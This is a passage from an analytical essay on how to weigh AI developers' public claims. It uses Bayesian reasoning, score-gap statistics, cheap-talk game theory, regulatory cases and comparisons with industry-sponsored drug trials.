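The same evidence is easy to count twice. The base rate comes from claims that developers chose to announce, so it already reflects their habit of announcing good news. The likelihood ratio should cover only how this announcement differs from a typical one. Similarly, if a chief executive repeats a number from the launch post in an interview, the interview adds almost no evidence.

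### An announced score

Suppose a developer announces a score of 80% on a benchmark. In the matched pairs that Donahue collected for SPAR Research, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than outside scores, so the best estimate of the outside score is 75%.

A single score is much less predictable than that average, because the individual gaps have an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points.

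If the gaps follow a bell curve, the outside score has a 95% chance of being between 53% and 97%, and a 50% chance of being between 68% and 82%. It has about a one in three chance of being 80% or higher.

The same announcement looks much more reliable if the benchmark is like GPQA Diamond. The eight gaps in Epoch AI's comparison average 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.65, which suggests an outside score of about 79%, give or take 3 points. The narrow range is reasonable for a multiple-choice test without tools, but the wide one is safer for a test whose scores depend heavily on the harness.

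The bell curve is only an approximation. Donahue's gaps are skewed, so the typical outside score is probably somewhat above 75%, but the worst cases are worse than the curve would predict. To keep data-entry errors from distorting the results, SPAR separately flags pairs whose gap is more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average. If some of those gaps were genuine, the true spread is wider than 11 points. The method also fails near the top of the scale, where an announced 97% would give a range with an upper end of 114%.

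### Comparing two developers' scores

Suppose one developer announces 83% and another 80%. If both exaggerate by the same amount on average, the exaggeration cancels out when their scores are compared, but the random errors don't. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 11 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15.6 points (11 × √2). A 3-point lead is 0.19 of that, which gives a 58% chance that the higher-scoring model is better if the errors are normally distributed.

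With Epoch's spread of 1.65 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the same lead gives a 90% chance.

| Announced lead (points) | Chance that the leader is better, spread of 11 | Chance that the leader is better, spread of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 90% |
| 5 | 63% | 98% |
| 10 | 74% | over 99% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% |

Excluding Mistral's model reduces the spread in Epoch's data to 1.0 point, which would raise the 90% to 98%. But seven gaps are too few to measure a spread precisely.

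These percentages assume that the two developers' errors are independent. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, perhaps because both developers tune their harnesses to the same test, more of the error cancels out. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the 58% would rise only to 61%.

The 58% and 90% are also calculated as if the reader had no idea beforehand how far apart the models were. Leading models are often close together, which makes a lead more likely to be luck. If the true differences between rivals had a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the 58% would fall to 52% and the 90% to 88%.

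Unequal setups probably account for a large part of Donahue's 11-point spread. Independent errors combine by their squares, so if setups alone produced a spread of 10 points, all other sources would produce a spread of only about 4.6 (10² + 4.6² ≈ 11²). Two models tested in the same harness would then have only the smaller error, and a 3-point lead would mean a 68% chance that the leading model is better. The 10-point figure is a guess, but Donahue's spread is probably too wide for scores from a single, fair comparison.

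### A promise with a date

For a dated prediction, the base rate often rests on very few cases. A company that has kept all three of its past promises shouldn't get a probability of 100% for its fourth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple correction. If k of n past predictions came true, the probability that the next one will is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Three out of three becomes 4/5, or 80%, and a company with no record gets 50%. The correction matters less as the record grows. A record of 40 out of 60 gives 66.1% with the correction and 66.7% without it. Six of the 11 gradable predictions in the previous section's tally came true on time, so the rule gives 7/13, or 54%.

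A hypothetical company has kept four of its six release promises and now promises a new model within 12 months. The rule gives a 62.5% chance (5/8, or odds of 5/3) that it will keep this promise.

Bayes' rule can update this figure as time passes. Suppose nine months go by without a release. If the company is going to keep its promise and a release is equally likely in every month, the chance of nine months without one is 1/4. If the company is going to miss the deadline, that chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds that the company keeps its promise fall to 5/12, a probability of 29%. Companies probably release more often near their deadlines, which would make the silence weaker evidence of a missed deadline. If the chance were 1/2 instead of 1/4, the probability would be 45%.

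Laplace's rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the record began, and that the new promise is like the old ones. Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but pointed out that someone who knows why the sun rises should be far more confident. In the same way, if customers are already testing the promised model, that is much better evidence than the company's record.

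### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly help or harm the speaker and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a company that has to give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will say she is able either way, so her claim has a likelihood ratio of exactly one and the company learns nothing from it.

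AI developers' interests only partly match their customers'. Developers want customers to think highly of a model, but a customer who buys it for work it can't do will be disappointed and may leave. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when interests partly conflict in this way, the speaker can credibly communicate only a rough range, which gets rougher as the two sides' interests diverge.

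A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants customers to overestimate it by 10 points. An exact figure isn't credible, because customers would subtract 10 points and the developer would respond by adding 10 more. But if the developer can say only "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30, customers will assume the midpoint of the stated range, either 15 or 65.

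A developer whose model is at 29 would like customers to believe 39. Saying "low" leads them to believe 15, which is 24 points away, and saying "high" leads them to believe 65, which is 26 points away, so the developer does better with "low", the honest answer. At 31, the developer would like customers to believe 41, and "high" becomes the better choice. A developer just below the boundary doesn't gain by exaggerating, because "high" would raise customers' belief too far. Talk can convey at most two ranges when the bias is 10 points, and it conveys nothing when the bias is 25 points or more.

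Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They also note that listeners usually start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" That question is worth asking about any announcement. The model also leaves out reputation, which gives a company that expects to make many more announcements another reason to be accurate.

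### Claims that outsiders can check

A precise number is more credible than a vague one only if someone can check it. "Twelve times as productive" is precise, but outsiders can't measure it, so it is still cheap talk. A score on a named benchmark, with the harness and reasoning effort stated, is more credible because outsiders could expose a false one within days and embarrass the developer. Theorists treat checkable claims separately from cheap talk, and *Signaling Games* (2007) covers them under verifiable information.

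In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined several launch announcements and concluded that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, while headline claims are often misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both published accurate scores but made unfair comparisons. Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with a prompt that had the model reason step by step, but listed other models' scores without that prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it.

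Open weights make a claim more credible because the developer can't control who tests the model. They don't guarantee accuracy, as Alibaba's unreproduced ARC-AGI-1 score for Qwen3 shows. If a named outside tester has already published its own result, that is stronger evidence. The statement "We are working with outside evaluators" is much weaker because a developer could make it before getting bad results.

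A missing result is also evidence if the developer could easily have reported it. Chan noticed that the GPT-4o announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3, and he wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the others. Suppose developers omit 10% of their good results and 70% of their bad ones (invented figures). A good result is then one-seventh as likely to be omitted as a bad one, so an omission lowers the probability of a good result from 50% to 12.5%. This reasoning works only for benchmarks that the developer would normally report, so a missing score on an obscure test is weak evidence.

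### Interviews, launch posts, system cards and filings

The same claim can deserve more or less trust depending on where a company makes it. In an interview, a speaker has little time to check a figure and can later say that people misunderstood. A company spends more time preparing a launch post, but writes it to sell the model. A system card is a technical document about a model's tests and risks, written partly for researchers who will look for mistakes. A securities filing is written for investors and regulators, and false statements in it can lead to legal penalties.

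Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research trusts precise, non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards because, he says, "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He disputed Amodei's interview remark about AI-written code, and also considered false a similar claim that an Anthropic employee had made at a conference. He suggested that the company publish the figure in a system card or similar document and explain exactly what it counted.

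The table shows how much the choice of channel could matter for a claim about a company's own operations, if the reader thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true before hearing it. The chances in the second and third columns are guesses.

| Channel | Chance of the statement if true | Chance of the statement if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
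| Launch post | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| System card | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| Securities filing | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

The securities filing is the strongest evidence in the table. A company would rarely make such a claim there even if it were true, but would be far less likely to do so if it were false.

Companies that make false claims about AI risk legal action. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought its first cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. According to Fortune (2024), the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use AI to predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC said Delphia didn't have that ability. In January 2025 the SEC brought its first such case against a listed company, according to the wiki State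 of AI. Presto Automation had sold restaurants a voice system for taking orders without telling investors that another company owned the technology, or how often people had to step in. *The First Real Test*, an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes cases ranging from settlements with companies to parallel civil and criminal charges against individual officers.

Advertising claims also carry legal risk. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the model had been prepared only for academic writing, so the claim failed partly because it was applied to other kinds of text. The FTC says its final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence whenever it makes a claim about how well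 such products work, and to keep that evidence.

But the threat of penalties alone doesn't make a filing reliable. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Delphia made false statements in its SEC filings as well as on its website from 2019 to 2023. The penalties were small, and Presto paid nothing. None of these companies was a leading AI developer, and none of the cases concerned a benchmark score, so the cases are weak evidence of how regulators would treat an exaggerated score from OpenAI or Google. American securities law also gives some protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings, so a filing is better evidence of a company's past actions than of its future ones.

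### The comparison with drug trials

Drug companies have been testing their own products for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have measured the resulting bias. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices had favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. It found no sign that the sponsored studies used worse methods by the usual standards, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which resembles Chan's finding about accurate scores under misleading headlines.

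To rule out the possibility that companies simply sponsor trials of better drugs, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in just one of three trials with other funding.

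Most of the effect came from publication bias, because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. Selection like this makes each published result weaker evidence, even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a trial favors a new drug 70% of the time if the drug is really better and 20% of the time if it isn't. A favorable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If the sponsor publishes every favorable result but only half of the others, 82% of published trials will favor a better drug and 33% will favor one that isn't better. The ratio falls to about 2.5. (These numbers are invented.)

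A developer that runs a model on 30 benchmarks and publishes the best 15 weakens its evidence in the same way. In medicine, the remedy was to register trials in advance, which leading journals began to require for publication in 2005. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect afterwards, though other changes at the time may have contributed. An AI developer could similarly publish its list of benchmarks and settings before it has any results, as CAISI did with its nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

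The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average and takes far longer than a benchmark run, so outsiders can catch a bad benchmark score much sooner. But drug trials have standard outcomes and regulators who review them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap between those rates could partly reflect which drugs companies choose to test, a problem Oostrom's comparison avoids.

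### Reasons to understate

Developers sometimes benefit from making a model look weaker than it is. A finding that it could help someone build a weapon may bring restrictions, delay a release or frighten customers. So a claim that a model is safe because it can't do something deserves as much suspicion as a boast about its abilities.

Chan gives an example from OpenAI's research on whether GPT-4 could help people with biological weapons. Experts and students worked on five stages of the task, from forming an idea to releasing the agent. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and made its threshold for statistical significance five times as strict, a common precaution against chance results. None of the improvements met that threshold. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and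 that combining them gives a significant improvement for experts. OpenAI may have chosen its method for purely statistical reasons, but the method also gave the result that was more convenient for the company.

Sponsored drug trials offer little guidance on whether companies understate harm. Cochrane found no clear difference between sponsored and other studies in how often they reported favorable results on side effects. But the estimate was based on only four papers and was so imprecise that sponsored studies could have reported such results anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93 times as often as other studies.

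Developers may also understate their progress to keep their methods secret. A developer that has found a better way to train models may not want rivals to know how well it works. That may be one reason Anthropic was so vague in public about its research speedup, though it may also have wanted to avoid alarming people.

Many statements reach audiences that want opposite things. Investors may be glad to hear that a model is excellent at hacking, while regulators may see it as a danger. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest with the first, or less honest. A public statement about hacking ability may therefore be more trustworthy than a private one to investors alone. If a company gives the two audiences different accounts, readers should allow for each account being skewed toward what its audience wants to hear.

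A company's claims are the strongest evidence when they go against its own interest. OpenAI reported in its launch table that GPT-6 Astra scored behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, and it is hard to think of a reason to publish that if it were false.

### Discounting the checkers

An outside test can also be wrong, because the tester may fail to get the model's best performance. A developer knows which prompts and settings suit its model, but an outsider may have only a few days, a generic harness and a limited budget.

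Bayes' rule can account for the chance that a true claim fails a test because of a poor setup. Suppose a claim has a 75% chance of being true before anyone tests it. In a generic harness, a true claim fails 20% of the time because of a poor setup, and a false claim fails 90% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 20/90, or about 0.22, which lowers its probability to 40%. If the tester used the developer's own harness and settings, a true claim might fail only 5% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why a failure in the developer's own setup is much stronger evidence against a claim. A second failure in the same generic harness would add little, because it would probably have the same cause.

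A benchmark can be faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a test that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. In another case, after researchers corrected the questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared. Several checkers who use the same faulty benchmark can agree and still be wrong.

Funding can also influence testers, as people feared when they learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside organizations run all the benchmarks in model announcements, that none of these organizations depend on a single funder, and that AI companies hold no seats on their boards. This would reduce the pressure on testers, but they would still need developers' cooperation to test a model before release, and developers might refuse to work with a tester known for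 harsh reports.

The scores that AI developers publish for their competitors deserve skepticism because rivals are not neutral testers. In drug trials, Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when comparing trials funded by different companies than when comparing company-funded trials with academic or government ones, which makes sense because each company has a reason to favor its own drug.

National interest especially complicates claims about China. Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence, and attributes this to loopholes in export controls and to distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to make the threat seem close and its rivals' success seem undeserved. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* says that some Americans play Chinese models down because they don't want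 to believe the competition is close, while others praise them to argue against regulation at home or for international rules. Chinese developers promote their own products.

Because checkers' motives vary so widely, it matters which result a checker's interest favors, not just whether the checker has an interest. A result that goes against that interest deserves more weight, such as CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks. Agreement between checkers with opposing interests also deserves more weight, provided they used different tests.
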